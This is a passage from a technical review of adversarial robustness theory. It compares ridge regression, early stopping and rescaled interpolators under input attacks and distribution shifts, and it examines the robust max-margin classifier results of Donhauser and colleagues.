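In their section on regression, Donhauser and colleagues write that ridge solutions correspond to early-stopped ones, so their ridge result also shows that early stopping benefits robustness. In their conclusion, however, they say that simulations indicate similar benefits and leave a formal proof for future work. The second claim is safer, because ridge regression and early stopping follow different paths and the cited correspondence is approximate.

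### Halving the exact fit

Multiplying the interpolator by a constant c leaves the fraction 1 − c unlearned in every direction where the inputs vary. This is the most even filter available. To see this, fix the mean of g. Since g(0) = 1 for every method, this also fixes the average of g over the positive eigenvalues. The mean of the squares is then lowest when g takes the same value at all of them. Among all filters with a given mean, the rescaled interpolator therefore has the lowest R and the lowest P, and so the lowest robust risk for any ε. Its two quantities are

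R = 1 − 1/γ + (1 − c)²/γ

P = c²(1/γ)(1 − 1/γ)

The table compares the methods at γ = 4 and ε = 0.4. The ridge penalty is close to the one that minimizes the robust risk. Ridge with this penalty happens to have the same parallel error as the halved interpolator, and the stopping time is chosen to give that error too.

| Method | Parallel error | R | P | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact fit | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 1.019 |
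| early stopping, t = 0.19 | 0.875 | 0.820 | 0.054 | 0.963 |
| ridge, λ = 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.817 | 0.051 | 0.955 |
| exact fit × 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.047 | 0.945 |

Halving the estimator is almost exactly the best rescaling here. The best stopping time is near t = 0.15 and gives a robust risk of about 0.963. Early stopping therefore does somewhat worse than ridge, and both do worse than rescaling.

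The advantage of rescaling is larger at γ = 2. Multiplying the interpolator by 0.75 gives a robust risk of 0.728, against 0.746 for the best ridge fit and 0.766 for the exact fit, so rescaling reduces the exact fit's robust risk by nearly twice as much as ridge does. Part of this advantage comes with a higher standard risk, 0.531 instead of 0.517. But a constant of 0.81, which gives the same standard risk as the ridge fit, still gives a robust risk of only 0.731. At γ = 8, where the best ridge fit barely beat the zero predictor, the best constant is about 1/6 and the robust risk is 0.997. This is 0.003 better than predicting zero, about twice the gain from ridge but still negligible.

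The exact fit's weights point in a poor direction, and rescaling cannot change that. Ridge and early stopping change the direction but make it worse. At γ = 4, for the exact fit and any multiple of it, the squared length of the component orthogonal to θ* is 3 times that of the recovered part of θ*. The ratio is about 3.3 for the ridge fit in the table and 3.5 for the early-stopped one. The whole benefit of regularization in this model therefore comes from shrinking the weights.

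Ali and colleagues prove a result that helps explain the ranking. Gradient flow stopped at time t is exactly the solution of a ridge problem whose penalty is s/(exp(ts) − 1) in a direction with eigenvalue s. At t = 0.19, this penalty falls from 4.8 at s = 1 to 2.0 at s = 9, while ordinary ridge applies 3.5 everywhere. Halving the interpolator corresponds to a penalty of s, which rises from 1 to 9. Early stopping and ridge both shrink the estimate less in directions where the training inputs vary more, and this effect is stronger for early stopping.

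With noisy labels, there is a good reason to trust directions with larger s more, because the noise in the interpolator's weights is proportional to 1/s. Ali and colleagues note that for Gaussian noise and a Gaussian signal with no preferred direction, ridge with the right λ has the lowest expected standard risk of any estimator. Without noise, the interpolator recovers θ* perfectly in every direction with s > 0, however small s is. With isotropic inputs, the eigenvalues also carry no information about θ*, because they reflect only which inputs happened to be drawn. Treating the directions differently then adds unevenness without any benefit.

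More strongly, no estimator can beat the best rescaling of the interpolator on average if the learner has no prior reason to favour any direction for θ*. The training data determine the interpolator, but the rest of θ* is equally likely to point in any direction orthogonal to the span of the inputs. Because the robust risk is convex, placing weight outside the span cannot lower it on average. Among weight vectors in the span with a given component along θ*, the shortest is a multiple of the interpolator, and it has the lowest R and P.

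The best constant is also easy to find in this model. It depends on ε and on the squared length of the interpolator relative to that of θ*. The learner knows the interpolator and can estimate the squared length of θ* from the variance of the noiseless labels, so it needs no held-out examples. Halving the weights is the same as fitting the training data exactly after halving every label. The most robust estimator here is thus an exact fit to labels that are all deliberately wrong, because an attacker can exploit any weight the model has.

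### Bounds that relate early stopping to ridge

Ali and colleagues compare gradient flow at time t with ridge at λ = 1/t. This choice makes the two filters similar, though no choice of λ makes them equal at every eigenvalue. They prove that the expected squared distance of the gradient-flow weights from the true weights is at most 1.6862 times that of the ridge weights. The bound holds for every t and for any true weights and training inputs.

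Their proof treats the error from unlearned signal and the error from label noise separately. The factor of 1.6862 comes entirely from the noise. The inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x) shows that gradient flow stopped at time t leaves no more of the signal unlearned in any direction than ridge with λ = 1/t. So with noiseless labels and isotropic inputs, the standard risk of early stopping is never above that of ridge.

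Gradient flow's advantage over ridge in standard risk does not carry over to the robust risk, because learning more in each direction also raises P. At γ = 4, ridge with λ = 3.5 corresponds to gradient flow stopped at t = 0.286. Gradient flow has a lower standard risk than ridge, 0.792 against 0.817, but a larger orthogonal component, 0.083 against 0.051. With ε = 0.4, its robust risk is higher, 0.969 against 0.955.

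Even if the bound held for robust risk, it would not settle whether early stopping helps. At γ = 4, the best ridge penalty lowers the robust risk by about 6%, so an estimator whose risk is only guaranteed to be within 69% of ridge's could be much worse than the exact fit.

Ali and colleagues also compare the two methods at their best tuning, averaging over true weights with no preferred direction. The lowest risk of gradient flow is then between 1 and 1.2147 times the lowest risk of ridge. In their simulation with 500 examples, 1,000 features and noise as strong as the signal, the ratio was 1.0036. When they matched the two methods by the length of their weight vectors instead of by λ = 1/t, the risks differed by at most 0.5% along the whole path. We can learn little about noiseless labels from these comparisons, because both methods then reach their lowest standard risk by fitting the data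 exactly.

They also derive the limit of the gradient-flow risk for large d and n as an integral over the limiting eigenvalue distribution. With no noise and isotropic inputs, this integral reduces to the mean of exp(−2ts), which agrees with the formula for R above. They do not consider attacks, so they have no counterpart to P.

### Robust guarantees with unlimited data

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, prove guarantees for the robust risk itself, but in a different setting. They assume unlimited training data, so Σ̂ equals the true covariance Σ of the inputs and gradient flow converges to the true weights. Their attacker can use inconsistent perturbations, so even the true weights have a robust risk of ε² times their squared length.

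With isotropic inputs and true weights of length 1, training to the end is optimal for attack budgets ε up to √(2/π) (about 0.80). Between 0.80 and √(π/2) (about 1.25), the best model is a shrunken copy of the true weights, and above 1.25 it is the zero predictor. At ε = 1, the true weights and the zero predictor both have a robust risk of 1, while the true weights scaled by one half have a robust risk of about 0.90 (calculated from the formula of Scetbon and Dohmatob).

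In the finite-sample model of Donhauser and colleagues, by contrast, stopping early helps for any positive ε. The difference comes from the standard risk at the end of training. With unlimited data, this risk is zero, and its square root, which enters the cross term of the robust risk, grows in proportion to the distance from the true weights. Stopping even slightly early therefore increases the cross term, and it helps only if the attack is strong enough. With fewer examples than features, the standard risk is already large at the end of training, and stopping slightly early hardly increases it.

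Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that for Euclidean attacks, gradient flow stopped at the right time always has a robust risk at most 1.6862 times the lowest that any linear model can reach. They use a 2021 result by Xing, Zhang and Cheng that the best linear model under such attacks is a ridge solution, and compare gradient flow at time t with ridge at λ = 1/t. Gradient flow leaves no more of the signal unlearned, and its weight vector is at most 1.2985 times as long. A longer weight vector has the same effect as a larger attack budget, and squaring 1.2985 gives the factor of 1.6862.

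For isotropic inputs, early stopping is exactly optimal. All eigenvalues of Σ are then equal, so gradient flow learns every direction at the same speed and moves in a straight line from zero to the true weights. Stopping at any time therefore gives a plain rescaling of the true weights, and every ridge solution, including the best one, is also such a rescaling.

The guarantee fails when the attacker can perturb the input more in some directions than in others. Scetbon and Dohmatob measure perturbations in a Mahalanobis norm, under which moves of the same Euclidean length can have different sizes. Their counterexample has two isotropic features, with true weights 1/√m and 1. The attacker can move the first feature by up to ε√m but the second by only ε/√m. The best response is to ignore the first feature, which contributes little to the true value and is easy to attack. Early-stopped gradient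 flow can only shrink both weights by the same factor. For m = 100 and ε = 0.4, its best robust risk is about 0.162, while using only the second feature gives 0.018 (calculated here). The ratio of the first risk to the second grows without limit as m increases.

Their remedy is to transform the features to match the attacker's norm before running gradient descent, which amounts to giving features different learning rates. This restores the factor of 1.6862 but requires knowing which attack to expect. They also propose a two-stage method that first estimates the true weights and the covariance, then minimizes a close approximation of the robust risk. This method comes within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum for any norm, apart from estimation error. With fewer examples than features and no special structure in θ*, that error does not go away as d and n grow together.

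Plain rescaling can also fail badly under ordinary Euclidean attacks if the features have very different variances. Scetbon and Dohmatob study inputs in which the k-th feature has variance k^(−β) for some β > 1, with random true weights of similar size on all features and an attack budget of 1/√d. As d grows, the robust risk of the best rescaling stays at a constant level, while the lowest achievable risk goes to zero, roughly as 1/√d for β = 2. Features with tiny variances contribute almost nothing to predictions on clean inputs, but an attacker can move them as far as any other feature. Early stopping hardly learns the weights on these features, and its robust risk stays within a factor of 1.6862 of the optimum, whereas rescaling shrinks every weight by the same factor. Here the variances determine which weights the model can drop with little loss of accuracy, so the advantage of plain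 rescaling in the isotropic model isn't a reason to prefer it in general.

### Exact dynamics under adversarial training

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent under a Euclidean budget, with a fresh Gaussian example at each step. As the dimension grows, the robust risk during training concentrates around a deterministic curve described by a system of differential equations.

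For least squares with inputs from a single Gaussian distribution, the robust risk during adversarial training evolves like that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty, up to constants that do not depend on the dimension. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem whose penalty is the limit of the adaptive one. Donhauser and colleagues had found that the adversarial training loss contains a ridge penalty and a cross term. Sabelli shows how the two combine into a single effective penalty at the end of training.

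Adversarial training also makes the learning rate harder to choose. On noiseless data without attacks, a suitable constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the optimum. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this under adversarial training.

The perturbations in this analysis are inconsistent, as in Scetbon and Dohmatob's work. Every example is new, so there is no fixed training set to fit exactly. The results therefore describe how attacks during training produce regularization, but not whether stopping early improves on an exact fit to a fixed noiseless sample.

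## A fixed shift in the average input

In the results so far, an attacker sees each test input and picks the perturbation that hurts most. Ordinary changes in data are rarely so targeted. For example, recalibrating a sensor may move every input by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose every test input moves by the same vector δ, with length at most ε and orthogonal to θ*, so the true values don't change. Some ridge fit still beats the exact fit on the shifted inputs, but by much less than under attack, and predicting zero is never the best choice.

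### Bounding the shift by the attack

In an appendix, Donhauser and colleagues define a distributionally robust risk, which is the largest expected error over test distributions whose mean has moved by at most ε in a direction orthogonal to θ*. In Lemma A.3 they prove that this risk is never larger than the robust risk. This holds because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for every input can also choose the same one every time, and so can do at least as much damage as any fixed shift.

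As written, the paper's definition restricts only the mean of the test distribution. It therefore allows a distribution with the right mean and a huge variance, on which almost any model has a huge error, so the lemma would fail. The proof assumes that the shift only translates the input distribution, and the lemma holds in that case.

The motivation for studying this shift comes from research on causal prediction. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, considers data from several environments, such as different countries, and looks for the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case error over all environments, including unseen ones. He assumes that an environment can change the features but cannot act directly on the outcome or alter how the outcome depends on the features. The best predictor then uses the causal weights, which are the weights on the features that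 directly determine the outcome. In the noiseless linear model, θ* plays the role of the causal weights.

Learning under a change of distribution is hopeless if the change can be arbitrary. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) lists several assumptions that make it possible. One is covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Another, as in adversarial robustness, is that each test point is a point from the training distribution plus a small arbitrary perturbation. A shift orthogonal to θ* is a covariate shift, and Lemma A.3 connects it to the adversarial assumption.

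The benefit of regularization depends on the restriction to shifts orthogonal to θ*. Suppose instead that δ can point in any direction and the true values change with the inputs, as they would if a cause of the outcome shifted. The worst shift then points along the model's error θ − θ*, and the risk is (1 + ε²)R. This is smallest when the standard risk R is smallest, which on noiseless isotropic data means λ → 0, so no ridge penalty would help. (This result and the numbers below for shifted inputs are calculations, not reported results.)

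### Why the cross term disappears

Let e be the model's error on an unshifted input. The shift adds the same amount, s = ⟨θ, δ⟩, to every prediction. The expected squared error is the average of (e + s)², which is R + 2s·(average of e) + s². The inputs have mean zero, so the errors average to zero and the middle term vanishes. The largest possible s² is ε²P, where P is the squared length of the orthogonal component, so

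worst-case shifted risk = R + ε²P

The per-input robust risk has the additional cross term 2ε√(2/π)·√(RP) because an attacker who sees the input can push the prediction up when it is too high and down when it is too low. A shift chosen in advance makes errors of one sign larger and errors of the other sign smaller, and these effects cancel over many inputs. If the test inputs did not have mean zero before the shift, the errors could have a nonzero average, and part of the cross term would return.

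In the two-feature example, the worst shift moves every point north by 0.4 and raises every prediction by 0.192. The exact fit then has a risk of about 0.68, compared with about 0.74 for the ridge fit with λ = 1. Under attack, the ridge fit had the lower risk, 0.87 compared with 0.92 for the exact fit. A smaller penalty of λ = 0.1 does slightly better than the exact fit under the shift, with a risk of 0.673 compared with 0.677.

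Bühlmann gives a similar formula for anchor regression, a method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues. The method uses observed variables, such as environment labels, that affect the features and the outcome but are not affected by them. The worst-case risk over a class of shifts is the squared error these variables do not explain plus a multiple of the squared error they do explain. It has no cross term because the shifts are uncorrelated with the noise. The training data already contain milder versions of the shifts, so the learner can estimate both parts and penalize errors in the directions where shifts are likely. Ridge regression does not use this information and shrinks the weights in every direction.

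Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The training data are usually not enough to identify the features whose relation to the outcome is stable, and a model limited to those features may predict poorly.

### How much a ridge penalty helps

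The table compares the exact fit with the best ridge fit at γ = 4, first for a fixed shift and then for an attack on each input.

| ε | Exact fit, shifted | Best ridge, shifted | Exact fit, attacked | Best ridge, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.780 | 0.7775 (λ ≈ 0.3) | 1.019 | 0.955 (λ ≈ 3.5) |
| 1 | 0.938 | 0.865 (λ ≈ 2.5) | 1.536 | 1 (zero predictor) |
| 3 | 2.438 | 0.974 (λ ≈ 33) | 4.233 | 1 (zero predictor) |

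At ε = 0.4, the best penalty lowers the shifted risk by only 0.3%, which would be hard to notice in an experiment. At ε = 1, it lowers the risk by about 8%, but it also reduces the share of label variation the model explains on ordinary inputs from 25% to 20%.

The exact fit is still never optimal. As under attack, a small penalty lowers P faster than it raises R, so the shifted risk initially falls as the penalty increases from zero, with a slope of −2ε²/γ². The slope under attack has an extra term proportional to ε, which dominates when ε is small. At γ = 4 and ε = 0.4, a small penalty therefore reduces the attacked risk about five times as fast as the shifted risk.

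The best ridge penalty also stays finite for every ε. Compared with predicting zero, a ridge fit with a very large λ lowers the standard risk by about 2/λ. The shift adds about ε²γ/λ² to the risk, which is smaller than this gain once λ is large enough. The damage from an attack, however, is proportional to 1/λ, like the gain.

For large ε, the best penalty under a shift grows roughly like ε²γ, and the advantage over the zero predictor shrinks toward nothing without reaching it. Plain rescaling of the exact fit does slightly better than ridge here too. Its lowest shifted risk is

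1 − 1/(γ + ε²(γ − 1))

which is below 1 for every ε. At γ = 4 this gives 0.777 for ε = 0.4 and 0.857 for ε = 1.

Even these modest gains assume the worst direction for the shift, that of the model's orthogonal component. With 4,000 features and 1,000 examples, a shift of length 0.4 in a random direction orthogonal to θ* would raise the exact fit's risk by less than 0.00001 on average. A sensor fault doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it is unlikely to cause a shift as harmful as the worst case by chance. Such a shift could happen if the irrelevant features that tend to change are also those on which the model has put weight.

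### Distribution shifts between a translation and an attack

Donhauser and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi for the general duality between distribution shifts and adversarial attacks. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, derive this duality for linear regression. They minimize the worst-case squared error over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

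If the limit applies to the largest distance any point moves, the problem is the same as adversarial training, in which every input has its own budget. If it applies to the root-mean-square distance, the budget can go mostly to the inputs with the largest errors. The root-mean-square limit gives a worst-case risk of (√R + ε√P)² for consistent perturbations of test inputs. The three worst cases differ only in the coefficient of the cross term 2ε√(RP), which is 0 for a fixed translation, about 0.80 for a separate budget per input and 1 for a shared budget. For the exact fit at γ = 4 and ε = 0.4, the risks are 0.780, 1.019 and 1.080, respectively. An estimator's robustness to distribution shift thus depends heavily on which shifts are allowed.

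Stefansson and colleagues also prove that, with more features than examples, training against a small enough shift gives the minimum-norm interpolator. The weights that minimize the adversarial training loss can therefore fit every unperturbed training example exactly, even though the loss cannot reach zero. Donhauser and colleagues, by contrast, write that adversarial training with inconsistent perturbations prevents interpolation. Moving away from the exact fit raises the loss in proportion to the budget, while the shorter weights this allows lower it in proportion to the budget squared, so the exact fit still minimizes the loss when the budget is small. With isotropic inputs, γ = 4 and 1,000 examples, this is true up to a budget of about 0.5. Training against attacks of size 0.4 would therefore return the exact fit and not improve robustness.

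### Worst-group accuracy in neural networks

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in large networks. They studied shifts in the proportions of known groups in the data. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that relies on the background can score well on average but fails on this rare group.

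They compared ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss on the worst group. The other two tasks were recognizing hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), where blond men are rare, and judging whether two sentences contradict each other (MultiNLI), where negation words are a misleading cue. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

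| Data | Regularization | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
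| CelebA | early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard regularization, the networks fitted nearly every training example in every group. Both training objectives were then close to their minimum, so group DRO had little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it did no better than ordinary training in this regime, although their Waterbirds result shows a gain of 17 points. Once regularization prevented an exact fit, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 8 to 47 points higher than with standard regularization, and its average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower. A stronger ℓ2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

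Donhauser and colleagues cite this work as evidence that overparameterized models need regularization to do well on all subpopulations. That is fair, but regularization alone did not help. Under ordinary training, a strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy by 39 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA, and early stopping lowered it by 53 and 16. This happened because when a network can't fit all the training data, its errors fall first on the rare group. In the linear model, a ridge penalty improves the worst case without any information about the shift, whereas group DRO needs group labels and some training examples from the worst-performing group.

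In both results, an exact fit does fine on average but worse than a regularized model in the worst case, and regularization can improve the worst case more than it hurts the average. The causes differ, though. Networks trained on Waterbirds rely on the background because it predicts the label in the training data. In the isotropic model, the irrelevant features are independent of the relevant feature, and the exact fit gives them weight only because there are too few examples to distinguish them from the relevant one.

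Later theory shows that this difference can reverse the effect of a penalty. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses ridge regression when irrelevant features correlate with relevant ones and the labels are noisy. With more examples than weights, the unpenalized fit learns no dependence on the irrelevant features on average. Adding a ridge penalty creates a dependence that first grows with λ and then shrinks.

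Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the true weights are (1, 0), and there is unlimited noiseless data. Regression without a penalty recovers the true weights. Ridge regression with λ = 0.87 gives about (0.50, 0.13), because splitting the weight between two correlated features makes the weight vector shorter. An attacker or a fixed shift could then change the prediction through the second feature, which should have no weight. Here the penalty creates the vulnerability that it reduces in the isotropic model with few examples.

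Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, with enough examples per feature, the penalty that minimizes ordinary test error lies in the range where increasing the penalty still increases reliance on irrelevant features. They then study random-feature models, which pass the inputs through a fixed random layer and train only the output weights. When such a model has far more parameters than examples, it behaves like linear regression with a positive ridge penalty, even if its own penalty is set to zero. It can therefore fit its training data exactly and still rely on irrelevant features as a ridge-penalized linear model does. With tanh activation, 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the effective penalty is about 0.05, enough to produce a visible dependence on the irrelevant features.

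## Adversarially trained logistic regression on noiseless labels

In the regression model, the learner fitted unperturbed inputs and faced an attacker only at test time. Donhauser and colleagues also studied linear classifiers trained on attacked inputs, as Rice and colleagues' networks were. A linear classifier can fit such data perfectly, and gradient descent then converges to the perfect fit with the largest margin. In simulations, a ridge penalty or early stopping still lowered this classifier's robust risk. Both also lowered its standard risk, unlike in noiseless regression.

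### How a classifier can fit attacked data perfectly

The inputs are isotropic Gaussian, as before, but each label y is now the sign of ⟨θ*, x⟩. The true weights are θ* = (1, 0, …, 0), so only the first feature determines the label. A classifier with learned weights θ predicts the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩. Its standard risk is the share of test inputs it misclassifies. Its robust risk is the share an attacker can make it misclassify by changing each of the d − 1 irrelevant features by at most ε.

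The training loss for one example is log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩)). The product y⟨θ, x⟩, called the margin, is positive if the prediction is correct, and the loss falls toward zero as the margin grows. Donhauser and colleagues replace each training input with its worst-case perturbed version before computing this loss and add a ridge penalty λ‖θ‖².

The worst perturbation has a simple form. A change δ in the input changes the margin by y⟨θ, δ⟩, the sum of yθⱼδⱼ over the features. The attacker can change each feature independently, so the sum is lowest when every δⱼ has size ε and the opposite sign to yθⱼ. Under consistent perturbations, the first feature stays fixed. The margin then falls by ε‖θ⊥‖₁, where θ⊥ contains the weights on the irrelevant features and ‖θ⊥‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The loss on the attacked example is

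log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩ + ε‖θ⊥‖₁))

The attack lowers the margin of every example by the same amount. Under inconsistent perturbations, the attacker can also change the first feature, so ‖θ‖₁ replaces ‖θ⊥‖₁. The formula for consistent perturbations requires θ* to have a single nonzero entry, because the worst consistent perturbation has no closed form in general.

Regression with squared loss cannot fit attacked inputs exactly, but a classifier only has to get the sign right. It can therefore tolerate a shift in its score if the score is large enough. If all the attacked margins are positive, they grow in proportion to the weights, and the loss approaches zero as the weights grow. Donhauser and colleagues call such training data robustly separable.

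With consistent perturbations, the data are always robustly separable, because the attack does not change the true weights' predictions. With inconsistent perturbations of size 0.1, the true weights misclassify, under attack, the roughly 8% of inputs whose first feature is within 0.1 of zero. The data can still be robustly separable if d/n is large, but only by classifiers that use irrelevant features to classify those inputs correctly.

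Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, identify the budget at which perfect fitting becomes impossible. For inconsistent ℓ∞ attacks, it is the largest margin that any θ with ‖θ‖₁ = 1 can achieve on all the unperturbed training points at once. Below this budget, the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights minimize it. Above it, the loss has a unique finite minimizer, which also minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of ‖θ‖₁.

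A ridge penalty keeps the weights finite even if the data are robustly separable. As λ shrinks to zero, the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles. For large margins, the loss of an example is close to exp(−margin), so the examples with the smallest attacked margins dominate the total. The direction therefore converges to the one with the largest smallest attacked margin among weight vectors of the same Euclidean length. This is the robust max-margin classifier. Equivalently, it is the direction of the shortest θ that satisfies, for every training example,

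yᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖θ⊥‖₁ ≥ 1

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved this limit for training without attacks, and Donhauser and colleagues note that extending it to attacks is straightforward. The term "robust max-margin" comes from *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020). Li and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent on the attacked exponential loss converges in direction to the same classifier.

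### Only the direction of the weights matters

Dividing θ by its length doesn't change a classifier's predictions, whether or not the inputs are attacked. Rescaling the exact fit beat both ridge and early stopping in the isotropic regression model, but it has no effect on a classifier. Regularization can therefore help only by changing the direction of the weights. Donhauser made this point to a reviewer who expected a large λ to ruin the classifier by shrinking its weights to zero.

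Both risks depend only on u, the cosine of the angle between θ and θ*, and t = ε‖θ⊥‖₁/‖θ‖₂, the amount by which the attack lowers the margin when θ has length 1. For Gaussian inputs, the standard risk is arccos(u)/π because the classifier errs on inputs that lie between its own boundary and the true one.

An attack succeeds if the unperturbed margin is at most t. For θ of length 1, the margin has the probability density 2φ(s)Φ(su/√(1 − u²)), where φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Adding the correctly classified inputs with margins between 0 and t gives

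robust risk = arccos(u)/π + ∫₀ᵗ 2φ(s)Φ(su/√(1 − u²)) ds

Donhauser and colleagues split the integral into an error function and a second integral, I(t, u). Their main text is correct, but their appendix mistakenly uses Φ in place of the error function inside I.

Two classifiers with the same standard risk can differ greatly under attack. With d = 8,000, ε = 0.1 and u = 0.9, the standard risk is 14%. If the weight on irrelevant features is spread evenly over 20 of them, t is 0.19 and the robust risk is 23%. If it is spread evenly over all 7,999, t is 3.9 and an attacker can fool the classifier on practically every input. (These figures, and the other risks in this section, are calculations from the formulas. Donhauser and colleagues present theirs as curves.)

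### What Theorem 4.1 predicts

The formulas above give the risks of a weight vector once it is known. Theorem 4.1 of Donhauser and colleagues predicts the risks of the trained classifier from λ, the attack budget and the ratio of features to examples. It assumes that d and n grow with d/n → γ and that the budget shrinks as ε = ε₀/√d, for a constant ε₀. Three properties of the trained weights then converge to constants:

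- ν∥, the weight on the relevant feature
- ν⊥, the Euclidean length of the weights on the irrelevant features
- δ, the sum of the absolute values of those weights, divided by √d

The limiting risks follow from substituting u = ν∥/ν and t = ε₀δ/ν into the formulas above, where ν² = ν∥² + ν⊥². The theorem covers ridge-penalized classifiers with λ > 0 and the robust max-margin classifier. Consistent and inconsistent training perturbations give the same limits because their losses differ only by the term ε|θ₁|, which vanishes as d grows.

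The budget has to shrink because ‖θ⊥‖₁ can grow like √d for weights of a fixed Euclidean length. Donhauser told another reviewer that without this scaling the attacked margins would vanish in the limit, and that the scaling gives predictions close to the simulations.

The proof uses the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, which Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi published in 2015, building on Gordon's work from 1988. Donhauser and colleagues first rewrite training as a problem in which the weights θ minimize an objective and a vector u, with one multiplier per example, maximizes it. The random training inputs enter this objective only through the term uᵀXθ, where X is the n × d matrix of inputs. If the rest of the objective is convex in θ and concave in u, the theorem lets them replace uᵀXθ with ‖u‖gᵀθ + ‖θ‖hᵀu, where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors with d and n entries. In the limit,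 the solutions of the original and simplified problems have the same lengths and averages. For 1,000 examples with 8,000 features, this replaces eight million random numbers with 9,000. These enter only through averages that converge to constants, which leaves an optimization over a few scalars. Because the labels depend on the first feature, Donhauser and colleagues treat that feature separately and apply the theorem only to the others, which are independent of the labels.

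The scalar problem has six variables for λ > 0 and seven for the robust max-margin classifier, and no closed-form solution. Donhauser and colleagues solved it numerically by setting the derivatives to zero and approximating the expectations by numerical integration. They report that this method becomes unstable for small γ.

The theorem therefore gives formulas for the risks but does not prove that the regularized risk is lower. In regression, the formulas were simple enough to show that a small penalty always helps. For classification, Donhauser and colleagues infer the benefit of a positive λ from numerical solutions for particular values of γ, ε and λ. The title of an earlier workshop version by Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues (2021), *Maximizing the Robust Margin Provably Overfits on Noiseless Data*, claims more than this evidence supports.

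Donhauser and colleagues used these solutions to compare the robust max-margin classifier with the ridge classifier with λ = 1, at ε = 0.05 and d/n between about 3 and 8. They also trained classifiers on 1,000 simulated examples, using consistent perturbations. The simulated risks followed the predicted curves, and the ridge classifier had the lower robust risk.

The improvement is modest at this budget. At d/n = 8, the robust max-margin classifier has a standard risk of about 20% and a robust risk of about 63%. As λ grows very large, these fall to about 19% and 51%. Always predicting +1 would give a robust risk of 50%, since no perturbation can change the prediction, so even the regularized classifier does no better than a constant prediction against this attacker.

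### What the simulations show at a larger budget

The main experiment used 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and a budget of ε = 0.1. Donhauser and colleagues trained with inconsistent perturbations, tested with consistent ones, and computed the risks from the closed formula. They fitted each model with a convex solver, so the results for small λ do not depend on how long gradient descent runs.

With a strong penalty, the smallest attacked margin on the training data was negative, so the classifier did not fit every attacked example. This margin became positive as λ decreased. Both risks rose substantially when λ decreased well beyond that point, and both were higher for the robust max-margin classifier than for the best ridge classifier.

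In regression, an exact fit means matching every label, but a classifier can get every attacked training example right and then still increase its margins. Much of the damage in this experiment occurred after the attacked training error had reached zero.

Gradient descent without a penalty gave the same pattern. Donhauser and colleagues started from zero weights and ran 500,000 steps, with a step size of 0.01 that doubled every 30,000 steps until step 300,000. Stopping early gave much lower standard and robust risks than continuing toward the robust max-margin classifier.

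Inconsistent perturbations could act as label noise, because about 8% of the training inputs can cross the true boundary within the budget while keeping their original labels. Since regularization is known to help with noisy labels, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the comparison with consistent training perturbations, which never cross the boundary. The robust risks were similar to those with inconsistent perturbations at every d/n they tried, and the regularized classifier still beat the robust max-margin one.

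This is good evidence against the noise explanation, although generating the perturbations for consistent training requires knowing which feature determines the label, and a real learner would not know this. Consistent training exempts the first weight from the ℓ1 term in the loss. Inconsistent training gives similar results at ε = 0.1, so the exemption makes little difference there.

### Average margins and smallest margins

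Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that a ridge penalty helps because it makes the weights sparser, with a smaller ratio of ‖θ‖₁ to ‖θ‖₂. They argue this by comparing the two ends of the range of λ.

If λ is large, the weights are small and so are the margins. The logistic loss is then nearly linear in the margin, at about log 2 − margin/2, so minimizing it approximately maximizes the average attacked margin. An example near the true boundary can have a small or even negative margin if larger margins on other examples compensate.

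If λ is close to zero, the weights are large and the smallest attacked margin dominates the loss, so every example must have at least a certain margin. The true weights cannot provide this because the first feature of some examples is almost zero. The classifier therefore has to use irrelevant features. In high dimensions, the training inputs are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so raising the margin of one example does little for the others. As a result, the classifier adds some weight in the direction of a large share of the training inputs, each of which has thousands of irrelevant features.

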